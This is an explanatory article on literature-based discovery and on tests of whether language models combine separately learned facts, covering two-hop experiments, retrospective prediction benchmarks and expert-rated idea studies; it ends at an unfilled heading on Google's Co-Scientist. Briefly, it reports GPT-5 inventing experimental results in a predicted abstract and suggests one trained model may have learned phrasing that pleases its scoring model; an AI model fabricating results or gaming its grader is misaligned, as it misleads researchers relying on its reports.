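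A well-supported hypothesis may already be known, and this is hard to check because some facts are so familiar that nobody states them in an abstract. A program that searches for earlier mentions will wrongly count these facts as discoveries. *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (Preiss, 2025) therefore uses language models at both the start and the end of the process. One model extracts statements from abstracts, the standard ABC step joins them into pairs, and another model is asked whether each pair is already known. Training on so much existing text is a handicap when a model has to generate new hypotheses, but it helps the model recognize known ones.

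In samples of 1,000 pairs, the filter marked 28 percent as known when the statements came from SemRep and 19 percent when they came from the language model, so the better extraction had already produced fewer known pairs. The filter sometimes marked a pair as known too readily. For example, it accepted a link between anticonvulsants and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, while describing only indirect reasons to investigate one. Such mistakes discard the pairs the search is meant to find. Pairs that pass the filter are unfamiliar but may still be false.

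### Why ranking matters more than proposing

When real discoveries are rare, even a very good filter can keep far more false pairs than real ones. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 of a million candidate pairs are real, and that a filter keeps 90 percent of the real pairs and only 1 percent of the others.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 100 | 90 |
| Other pairs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
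| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

The filter has removed about 99 percent of the list, but fewer than one in 100 of the remaining pairs is real. A laboratory that tested one pair a week would expect to wait about two years for its first success. For half of the remaining pairs to be real, the filter would have to let through only about one in 11,000 of the false pairs.

A second filter just as good would leave 81 real pairs and about 100 others, a very good list, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. Two language models reading the same abstracts will often make the same mistakes.

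For a crude search, an estimate of one real pair in 10,000 may be roughly right. Preiss and colleagues got 14.6 billion pairs from abstracts, and about one in 19,000 of these appeared as a stated relation in papers from the next five years, though many of those relations must have been trivial.

For SKiM-GPT's most impressive result, Freeman and colleagues gave the program the 20 strongest drug and gene links for breast cancer, and it sorted 19 correctly. But 16 of the 20 were genuine, and many involved standard cancer drugs such as olaparib and palbociclib. A filter that does well when four-fifths of the candidates are real could still be of little use when only one in 10,000 is.

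Programs can therefore propose links easily, but a link helps only if it ranks high enough for someone to read it. When Millikin and colleagues ran SKiM on the literature available before Swanson's papers, it listed both of his famous links, but fish oil ranked 462nd for Raynaud's and magnesium 822nd for migraine, so few doctors would have read far enough to see them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that systems compare claims and the evidence for them, instead of following every path between words, because most such paths mean nothing.

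### Searches that do not follow the ABC pattern

Some discoveries link ideas that have no shared middle term. The Argentine car mechanic Jorge Odón invented a device for difficult births after seeing a plastic bag used to pull a loose cork out of an empty bottle. Papers on obstetrics don't mention corks, so a program would have to find the *analogy* by describing the problem abstractly, as pulling a stuck object through a narrow opening without damage, and then looking for solutions in unrelated fields. Ordinary search engines are bad at this because they look for similar wording. *FIG-MAC* argues that retrieval should consider whether a solution would apply to the problem at hand.

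Other programs look for *gaps*, pairs of well-studied topics that hardly ever appear together. If two topics each occur in 10,000 of a million abstracts, about 100 abstracts should mention both by chance, so a pair that shares none stands out. This reverses the usual use of mutual information, which is to find topics that appear together more often than chance predicts. Most gaps exist because the topics are unrelated, so this search also needs a good filter.

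*Outliers* are papers that seem to be in the wrong field. A program can learn to sort migraine papers from magnesium papers by their vocabulary, then pick out the ones it misclassifies. A migraine paper that reads like a magnesium paper is a promising place to look for a connection between the two subjects.

Finding abandoned questions requires another kind of search. Swanson later became interested in links that a few papers had mentioned and nobody had followed up. A related method, negative consensus analysis, re-examines things that a field has decided do not happen. Standard open discovery misses all of these because its third step discards any pair that has already appeared together, even in a single forgotten paper. A program that applied this rule strictly in 1988 would have discarded the best of Swanson's discoveries, the link between magnesium and migraine, because Altura's 1985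 paper had already discussed the two together.

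## Controlled experiments on whether language models join facts they learned separately

A search program has to look up the papers on magnesium and migraine, but a large language model has already been trained on many of both, so one might expect it to find such links by itself. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and see a possible cure.

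Amodei had no full answer. He thought the models already knew enough, especially for biology, where discoveries depend on knowing many facts, but weren't yet skilled enough to put the facts together. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen recalled quipping in 2023 that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", though by 2025 he was less sure. Models may be unable to join two facts, or they may be able to but need someone to point out the right two.

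Patel's complaint about AI discoveries is out of date. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt writes that AI systems now resolve major open questions on their own. Patel himself says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve the famous Millennium Prize problems. But people had already posed those problems and were looking for answers. The person in Patel's question notices a cure that nobody was looking for, and success on famous problems doesn't show how often models do that. In June 2026, Patel was still discussing whether AI can find unnoticed connections between fields.

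### The two-hop test

If a model links magnesium with migraine, it may only be repeating a paper that did so. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts about fictional people, since existing text can't contain those facts.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024) made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked language models questions that combined the two facts, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. This is a *two-hop question* because the model has to work out that Russ's spouse is Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. Hay is the *bridge* between the two facts and has the same role as the B term in the ABC model.

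Balesni and colleagues taught the facts to four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, by *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on new text. Fine-tuning changes a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact and not just a sentence. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models how to join facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test.

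The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They answered the two-hop questions well when they could write out their reasoning first ("The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing"), but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer at once if both facts had been in the same training document. It could also do so without fine-tuning if both facts were in the *prompt* (the text a model receives along with the question), even alongside facts about ten other couples. The first exception isn't much help with undiscovered knowledge, because if two facts are in the same document, someone has already put them together.

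The model also did better when only one of the facts was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the statement that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked about the creator of that person's favorite language. The model recalled the invented facts correctly more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have scored about 64 percent, but it scored about 20 percent.

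### Why a stored fact may be out of reach

A language model passes text through layers in a fixed order to produce each word. To answer immediately, it has to find Hay in one layer and use it to find Showing in a later one. If the second fact is stored only in earlier layers, the model finds Hay too late to use it. This can't be the whole explanation, since facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, and the models still failed.

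They suspected that the problem was how the model represents the bridge. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce the word "Hay", while learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to produce "Showing" after reading "Hay". Neither requires the model's internal state just before it produces "Hay" to resemble its state after reading "Hay".

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found strong evidence that language models can recall newly taught facts but often fail to combine them with others. Shi changed facts that three models with seven or eight billion weights already knew. For instance, a model was taught that someone was now a citizen of Japan, then asked who was head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97 percent of the time but correctly answered only about 30 percent of these two-step questions, compared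 with 51 to 55 percent with their original facts. Many of the wrong answers gave the intermediate step, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a person.

Shi then recorded a model's internal state as it read "Japan" in a neutral sentence, and copied that state into the middle layers at the point where the question mentioned the person's country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised one model's accuracy from at most 28 percent to about 55 percent. The model could therefore use the second fact once the bridge was in a usable form. A training method designed to produce this form directly raised accuracy on the original test to between 62 and 71 percent, higher than the models had scored with their own knowledge.

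Whether a model can combine a fact with another may also depend on how that fact appeared in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented symbols, showing it each fact individually and some two-hop combinations. It learned to answer new two-hop questions, but only if the second fact had already been the second step of another question in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the model learns a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer, so its upper layers learn only to turn that answer into a word. Running the text through the same layers twice largely fixed the problem.

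This was a toy model, and large models may behave differently. If they behave the same way, they will have the most trouble combining facts that few people have ever used in an argument, which are the facts most needed in a search for undiscovered knowledge.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to use a single fact if the question comes from the wrong direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences that gave a description first and then the name of an invented person. Given a description, it produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time. Given a name, it produced the right description 0.1 percent of the time. Real facts showed a weaker version of the effect. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. (It knew that Tom Cruise's mother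 is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who her son is.)

This would matter for a search like Swanson's. Someone who starts from Raynaud's syndrome and reaches blood viscosity must ask what lowers blood viscosity, but the papers on fish oil put the fish oil first, as in "fish oil lowers blood viscosity". A model that can recall the fact only in that order would miss the link, even if it had been trained on the papers for both steps. This may be more of a problem for a finding from one obscure paper than for widely known facts, which appear in print in both orders.

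### How writing and retrieval help

When a model writes "Hay" as part of its reasoning, the word becomes part of its input. The model can then retrieve Hay's birthplace from the first layer onward, just as it would if asked about Hay directly.

*Retrieval*, finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, helps even more because the model no longer has to recall the facts from its weights. With "fish oil lowers blood viscosity" in the prompt, it can link fish oil to blood viscosity or blood viscosity to fish oil. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) calls this open-book question answering, as opposed to closed-book, where the model has only its weights.

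The choice of facts in the prompt also matters. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 500 facts about drugs and 19 questions that each required combining two of them. One question was about the potency of the drug that inhibits two particular proteins. The model answered none correctly from memory, six with all 500 facts in the prompt, and 15 when a retrieval system picked out the relevant facts. The test was very small, but the result suggests that giving a model the whole record, even if it fit in the prompt, would not be enough.

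Small models can fail to join facts even when they have very little to read. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year straight away. The best models, with eight billion weights, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated text. These models had received only basic training, on a trillion tokens, and Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning much earlier in training.

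Models that write out long chains of reasoning seem better at using what is in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), ordinary models worked out the structure of an artificial network from their prompts but often couldn't use it for another task. Most reasoning models did fairly well.

### Larger models on real facts

Ryan Greenblatt tested much larger models in a January 2026 post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One two-hop question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing out any reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Newer models may well have improved on these scores.

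Tests on real facts have to rule out shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because it has often seen that name near Johansson's, without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt's unusual pairing of Tesla's age with the periodic table makes such shortcuts unlikely.

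The best models can often join two familiar facts without written reasoning, so the complete failure on invented facts does not show that language models can't do it. But familiar facts are the easy case, since the age at which Tesla died is in a great many documents, while a finding about magnesium and spreading depression may be in only a handful.

### Evidence that accumulates in the weights

In another kind of experiment, models combined separate documents surprisingly well. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. No single document was enough to identify the unnamed city. After training, the models could often say that it was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances in the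 prompt. In other tasks, they worked out from individual flips that a coin was biased, and wrote a function's definition after seeing only its inputs and outputs. They were less reliable on complex patterns, and GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4.

Later experiments found similar effects in models' own behavior. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could report that the code it writes is insecure. In the other, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as if it were living in the 19th century.

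A likely reason this works when the two-hop test fails is that every distance concerns the same code number, so each document adjusts what the model associates with that number until "Paris" fits all the distances. Training on the facts about Russ and Hay does not push the model to connect Russ with Showing in this way. If so, ordinary training may be better at picking up the cumulative weight of many weak tests, one of the forms of hidden knowledge that Davies listed, than at finding the chains that Swanson looked for.

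### Noticing a link without being asked

A current model that writes out its reasoning can usually answer a question like the one about Russ, but that question indicates which facts to look up, first Russ's spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. A question about what might help people with Raynaud's doesn't mention blood viscosity, so the model has to come up with it, along with dozens of other things that might matter. If nobody asks about Raynaud's at all, nothing prompts the model to recall either fact.

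In *LLM Daydreaming*, a reply to Patel's question, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that language models lack an equivalent of daydreaming. People keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes connect two things they learned years apart, but a language model runs only when prompted. Branwen proposes a background process that picks two stored ideas at random, has a model look for a connection, and has a second model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results would go back into the store, where they could combine with other ideas.

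Nearly all pairs would be useless, so this would be expensive. Branwen guesses it could make a model up to 20 times as costly to run. A search of the whole medical literature could cost far more. Taking one finding from each of the 34 million abstracts that Millikin and colleagues used gives about 580 trillion pairs. Even at a hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent per pair, examining each pair once would cost about $58 billion. A cheap first filter could greatly reduce the cost, but Branwen points out that the most valuable links may be between the ideas that seem least related, and a filter based on similarity would discard those first.

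### What invented facts leave out

The two-hop test is much simpler than science. Everyone is born in one place, so the two facts about Russ and Hay determine the answer. In medicine, two true premises can lead to a false conclusion, as they did with the drugs for extra heartbeats, and a model with a perfect score on two-hop questions could easily make the same mistake.

The test also requires little judgment about which facts are relevant. Hay has few attributes besides a spouse and a birthplace, whereas fish oil has hundreds of reported effects, and Swanson had to recognize the few that mattered for cold fingers. He also had to judge whether those effects were large enough to justify a trial. Two-hop experiments can show that a model fails to join facts it knows, but measuring this kind of judgment requires real papers and results.

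## Retrospective tests: predicting discoveries from older literature

Retrospective tests measure how well a system predicts real scientific findings. Because the findings are already published, a researcher can check thousands of predictions without waiting for experiments. The hard parts are deciding what counts as a correct prediction and making sure the answers weren't already in the system's data.

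### Finding Swanson's links again

For decades, developers usually tested their programs against Swanson's discoveries. Fish oil and magnesium are the most popular choices, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. A developer typically gives the program papers published before Swanson's, enters the disease, and reports where the program ranks the remedy.

Wren ranked fish oil 1,025th and magnesium 166th using records up to May 2003, long after both discoveries were published, so the ranking wasn't a strict test. The later records probably made little difference for fish oil, because Wren found only five papers that mentioned it together with Raynaud's, and three of them were about text mining, including Swanson's own.

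Later programs did much better on magnesium. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, used only papers from before 1988 and ranked it first for migraine. They trained a classifier to discard unhelpful linking terms, which cut the number from 2,898 to 529, and accepted only elements, ions, isotopes, vitamins and lipids as answers. But someone looking for a new migraine treatment in 1987 would have had no reason to exclude every drug. Even with these filters, magnesium tied for first with carbon, and nitrogen came soon after, so the ranking did little to single out magnesium. Fish oil ranked no higher than 45th for Raynaud's.

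A rank also means little without the length of the list. In *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*, Sang, Yang and colleagues (2015) ranked magnesium 97th of 5,349 candidates with their own method, and 25th of 297 when they kept only the candidates that a second method had also produced. Magnesium's relative position was therefore worse in the shorter list, where it was in the top 9 percent rather than the top 2 percent. Neither method found Swanson and Smalheiser's link between indomethacin and Alzheimer's.

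Developers who know the answers can also adjust a program until it finds them. Suppose a program ranks 200 candidates, and a given choice of filters has a one-in-20 chance of putting magnesium in the top ten by luck. A developer who tries 20 independent choices has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, chance of at least one success. Even an honest developer can do this by keeping the filters that seem to work. Crichton and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery*, warn that programs tuned to a handful of known discoveries may not work on others. Developers have also made the search easier by using only part of the literature. Preiss and colleagues mention one replication that used only papers from 1983 to 1985.

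Pyysalo and colleagues (2019) responded in *LION LBD* by collecting newer discoveries about cancer, starting with 50 candidates from journals published between 2006 and 2016. Most developers have not done the same. Moreau (2023) argues in *Literature-based discovery* that the field is "built on sand" for this reason, and that nobody would accept a clinical study with so few patients as conclusive.

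### Cutting the literature at a date

Time-slicing replaces the few famous answers with everything that scientists published after a cutoff:

1. Choose a date and give the system only the papers from before it.
2. Have the system rank pairs of terms that no paper has yet linked.
3. Collect the links that first appear in later papers.
4. Count how many of the system's top predictions are among them.

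*Precision at k* is the share of the top k predictions that turn up in later papers. *Lift* is that precision divided by the success rate of random guessing. *Recall* is the share of later links that the system predicted.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 pairs are unlinked in 2015 and that papers from the next five years link 200 of them. A random guess has a 1 percent chance of success. If six of the system's top 50 predictions are among the 200, its precision at 50 is 12 percent, its lift is 12, and its recall at 50 is 3 percent. A scientist would do far better with this list than by guessing, but no paper from those five years would link any of the other 44 pairs.

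The method supplies many answers to check predictions against, but most of them are poor. When Preiss and Stevenson split the medical literature at the end of 2005, they found 1,193,495 new pairs in the papers of the next ten years, which is more than the number of discoveries medicine made in that decade. Moreau looked at pairs that merely occur in the same record, such as Ebola virus with professional burnout, and Alzheimer's disease with "elderly". A program can score well by predicting pairs like these.

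### Predicting materials and the people who study them

The best-known retrospective test concerned thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained word embeddings on about 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to that of the word "thermoelectric". A material could rank high even if no abstract had described it as thermoelectric.

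To test the method, they chose a series of cutoff years, retrained the embeddings on abstracts published before each one, and took the 50 top-ranked materials not yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, these were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. A compound of copper, gallium and tellurium that was reported to be a good thermoelectric in 2012 would have been among the top five predictions four years earlier.

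The lift of eight depends on an easy comparison, since any specialist would rule out many of the materials in the abstracts as thermoelectrics. When Tshitoyan and colleagues compared their predictions only with materials that had a band gap, an electronic property that good thermoelectrics usually have, the lift fell to three.

In 2023 Jamshid Sourati and James Evans showed that it also helps to know who is doing the research. They built a network that linked materials and properties to the authors who had written about them. If people who worked on a material also knew people who worked on thermoelectrics, someone was likely to try the material as a thermoelectric soon. Adding the authors improved predictions by up to 400 percent over using the content of papers alone. They found similar results for drugs and diseases.

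Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for "alien" hypotheses, which are plausible but which no one was well placed to think of. By design, few of these should appear in later papers, so the researchers could not judge them by publication and relied partly on theoretical calculations of the materials' properties. The calculations suggested that many of the hypotheses were promising. An ordinary retrospective test would count most of these predictions as failures, although they are the more interesting ones for finding undiscovered knowledge.

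### Naming the relation between two things

Language models can predict both whether a relation exists and what kind it is. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TruthHypo, a test built from relations among genes, chemicals and diseases. It includes only relations that first appeared in papers from 2024 onward and that more than one paper reported. A typical question asks whether a gene's activity rises with the amount of a chemical, falls with it, or has no relation to it.

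Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would be right 41 percent of the time. GPT-4o was right 62 percent of the time from memory and 67 percent with help from pre-2023 papers and a knowledge graph. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right 43 percent of the time from memory.

Xiong and colleagues also checked how many steps in a model's reasoning had support in the older record. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61 percent of the time overall, but 73 percent of the time when more than 80 percent of its steps had support. Checking for support is a useful way to filter the model's answers because it needs no new experiment.

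Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *BioVerge*, built a harder test with 177 diabetes-related links from 2024 and 12 kinds of relation. GPT-4o-mini chose the right relation 37 percent of the time without any papers, and 43 percent of the time with relevant older articles in its prompt. Their agent, which could search the literature, criticize its own hypothesis and revise it, scored 38 percent at best. The difference is only about nine questions, so the agent may not be worse than simple retrieval, but it showed no advantage.

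Both tests are closed discovery, so they don't show whether a model would notice that a pair is worth asking about.

### Reconstructing the idea of a later paper

In other tests, the system has to produce a whole idea. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) uses about 17,000 papers from eight fields, including physics, economics and biology. For each paper, a language model picked out two earlier "parent" papers whose ideas the later paper combined. The system being tested reads summaries of the parents and tries to state the later paper's main insight. Another model then scores the answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight.

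Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which roughly means that it got the topic right but missed the main contribution. Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model, did about as well. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B further, using only language-processing papers from before July 2023 and giving higher rewards for answers more similar to the real insight. On later papers from all eight fields, the resulting model, GIANTS-4B, scored 35 percent higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Since the training carried over to other fields, the model probably learned something general about how papers combine ideas, though it may also have learned to phrase answers in a way the scoring model rated highly. In a small check on 30 pairs of answers, two doctoral students also thought that GIANTS-4B came closer to the real insight than the original model did.

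Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, built seven prediction tasks from 98,000 recent AI papers. The most relevant asks a model to write the title and abstract of a future paper from the titles and abstracts of its most important references. They also used a similarity scale from 1 to 10:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same broad field | 1.27 |
| One of the references, copied unchanged | 4.31 |
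| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with access to the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

Copying a reference is a surprisingly strong baseline, and the best system beat it by only about a point and a half. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are not an upper limit.

Some predictions were very close. One paper from September 2025 described a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether a question is unanswerable. GPT-5, given only literature up to September 2024, wrote an abstract with nearly the same idea and scored nine out of ten. But it also made up results, reporting that the method had worked in experiments that no one had run.

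These tests also provide part of the answer by specifying which papers to combine. If someone had handed a doctor in 1985 one paper on fish oil and another on Raynaud's, and said that a future discovery combined them, most of Swanson's work would already have been done. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge that they test only the combining of papers, not the choice of which ones to combine.

### Safe predictions and novel ones

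A system can avoid being wrong by predicting only what everyone expects. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, measured how much accuracy a system loses when asked for original theories. They had GPT-4.1 write 2,856 small theories about AI, each containing one or more general laws. The model wrote some from memory and others after reading up to 100 papers per topic. The instructions stressed accuracy for some theories and novelty for others. Another model drew specific predictions from each law and searched papers from the second half of 2025 for tests of them.

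| Aim and source | Laws with at least one relevant test | Support among tested predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from memory | 45% | 88% |
| Accuracy, from papers | 51% | 90% |
| Novelty, from memory | 4% | 34% |
| Novelty, from papers | 16% | 61% |

Reading the papers greatly improved the model's novel theories but made little difference to its safe ones. This is some of the best evidence that a model can draw new and correct conclusions from existing papers, and that it needs access to the papers to do so. However, the later papers tested only 16 percent of the novel laws, and those may not be typical. The model was also overconfident, since it forecast that 76 percent of the novel predictions would hold.

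The 90 percent figure for safe theories is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers mostly publish methods that worked, so a bland prediction that a popular technique improves performance will usually find support. Jansen and colleagues note this bias, but comparing the theories with predictions that an ordinary graduate student could make would have helped to measure it.

The same bias toward safe ideas appears in a simulation by Ajith and colleagues, who chained several models together to produce a year of imaginary AI papers. These were less varied and less novel than the papers people wrote in that period.

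### What hits and misses mean

A hit shows that someone later published the link, not that the link is true. A program that had proposed estrogen for Alzheimer's before anyone else would have scored a hit when researchers took up the idea, even though trials later found no benefit. Sourati and Evans found that knowing who wrote the papers greatly improves the predictions, which suggests that a good part of what these tests measure is what scientists will choose to study.

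A prediction counted as a miss may be a true link that no one has tested. Suppose 40 of a system's 100 predictions are true, but scientists publish only ten of them in the next five years, along with five of the false ones. The test gives a precision of 15 percent, when the real figure is 40 percent. With different numbers the test could overstate precision, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the system is right. TruthHypo has a similar problem because it treats pairs with no recorded relation as unrelated.

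Retrospective tests underrate novel ideas most, because scientists are slow to follow them up. Wren found five papers on fish oil and Raynaud's, but three were about text mining. A test that required several independent confirmations might have counted this link, Swanson's most famous discovery, as a mistake.

### Leakage

A language model may also have been trained on the discovery it is asked to predict. He-Yueya and colleagues made GIANTS-4B by further training Qwen3-4B on papers from before July 2023, then tested it on later ones. But Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025, so its original training data could have included many of the test papers. That can't by itself explain why GIANTS-4B beat the original Qwen3-4B, since both had the same original training, but it may have raised both scores.

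*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) estimated the size of this effect. Each problem describes a new technology and lists 100 older ones, and the model has to put the ones the new technology depended on at the top of a ranking. Jansen compared each model's scores on papers from before and after its reported training cutoff. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.12, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.53 on the earlier papers and 0.48 on the later ones. The other language models' scores fell by between 0.02 and 0.06.

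So leakage seems to inflate scores only modestly on this task, though the later papers may also have been harder, and Opus 4.6 was tested on only 205 of them. The effect could be larger on a test like TruthHypo, where one remembered sentence can give the answer. Xiong and colleagues guarded against leakage by choosing models whose training ended before 2024, but a finding published in a journal in 2024 may have been online as a preprint in 2023.

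### Models that have read only old text

The most thorough protection is to train a model from scratch only on data up to the cutoff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed using a 1911 cutoff and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

In a small retrospective test in 2026, Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it the results of landmark physics experiments. Some of its answers stated that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, but the model was too small to reason reliably or develop either idea. Unlike a physicist in 1900, Hla also knew which experiments mattered and which sentences to look for in the output.

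The same year, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. With a few examples of computer code in its prompt, talkie could write some very short programs, but little more. In one case it turned a function that encodes a cipher into one that decodes it, which requires recognizing that one operation reverses the other. It could also give a few facts about the Second World War, because the date filters had missed some later text. Filters can easily miss such text when a library has the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a modern introduction.

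An earlier cutoff allows a more dramatic test but leaves less text to train on. If a model trained only on text up to 1911 failed to find general relativity, the reason might be that it had too little text to learn to reason well, even if that text contained all the physics it needed.

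## Prospective tests: from expert ratings to clinical trials

Prospective tests ask questions that nobody has answered yet, which is the surest way to keep the answers out of a system's training data. Unlike retrospective tests, they can also show whether a hypothesis holds up, even if it is too unfashionable for other scientists to have tested.

An expert can rate an idea in a few minutes, but carrying out an idea in computer science takes weeks, and a clinical trial can take years and cost millions of dollars. Researchers have put fewer ideas through the harder tests.

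### Asking experts what they think

SciMuse is a program that suggests joint projects for pairs of research groups. It draws on a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, in which two concepts are linked if they appear together in any of 58 million papers. GPT-4 writes the suggestions. For *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), Gu and Krenn asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate 4,451 suggestions from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The leaders gave a 4 or 5 to 1,107 of them, about a quarter. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in November 2026.

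The leaders didn't rate any ideas from human colleagues, so we can't tell whether a quarter is a good result. The study did compare ways of choosing what to combine. For some ideas, the program gave GPT-4 the two concepts that it predicted would have the most impact together. For others, it picked two concepts at random or gave GPT-4 only the titles of the two groups' papers. The leaders found all three kinds equally interesting on average. Predicting impact therefore did no better than choosing at random, which matters because literature-based discovery consists of choosing what to combine.

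The concept network was more useful for predicting which ideas scientists would like once Gu and Krenn had the ratings. They trained a small neural network to predict a leader's rating of an idea from its concepts' positions in the concept network, without using the idea's text. Its top three picks earned a 4 or 5 about 66 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for random picks.

Scientists' preferences may be a poor guide to undiscovered knowledge, however. The leaders preferred projects with people in fields close to their own, which would count against most of the links that Swanson looked for. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found the same preference on a larger scale. Evans, who had earlier worked with Sourati on "alien" hypotheses, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models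 had derived from their papers. The 6,749 who replied favored ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. None of the models spontaneously proposed that an effect does not exist, which human scientists do more readily.

Language models are cheaper judges than experts, but Evans found that their judgments agree only weakly with those of experts. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026) reports that small changes in test setup can also change whether a model judges an idea to be novel. This matters for the laboratory studies below because both of the main systems use language models to rank hypotheses.

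### Carrying the ideas out

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford have measured how far a good rating can be trusted. In their first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing wrote one idea each, and a language model produced ideas on the same topics. Other researchers, who didn't know which ideas were the model's, rated the AI ideas about 5.6 for novelty on a ten-point scale and the human ideas about 4.8. The result held up under several statistical tests, but The Decoder's *AI generated research ideas are more novel but there is a catch* noted some doubts about whether the AI ideas were feasible.

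For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the Stanford team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the first study to carry out. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, and reviewers again scored the work blind.

The AI ideas lost about two points overall between the proposal and the finished paper, while the human ideas lost about 0.6. This eliminated the AI's lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures. A reviewer who reads a proposal has to imagine the results. With the finished paper, the reviewer can see that a clever method barely improves on a simple one or costs far too much to run.

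This is one of the best-designed studies in the area because it has a human comparison group and the researchers could not choose their preferred ideas. It covers only one field, with 43 projects and ideas from a 2024 model. Current models may well do better, so the finding about ratings is likely to hold up longer than the finding about AI. If experts can be this wrong about ideas in their own specialty, a high score from a panel is weak evidence that an idea will work.

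### Leukemia and liver drugs from Google's Co-Scientist

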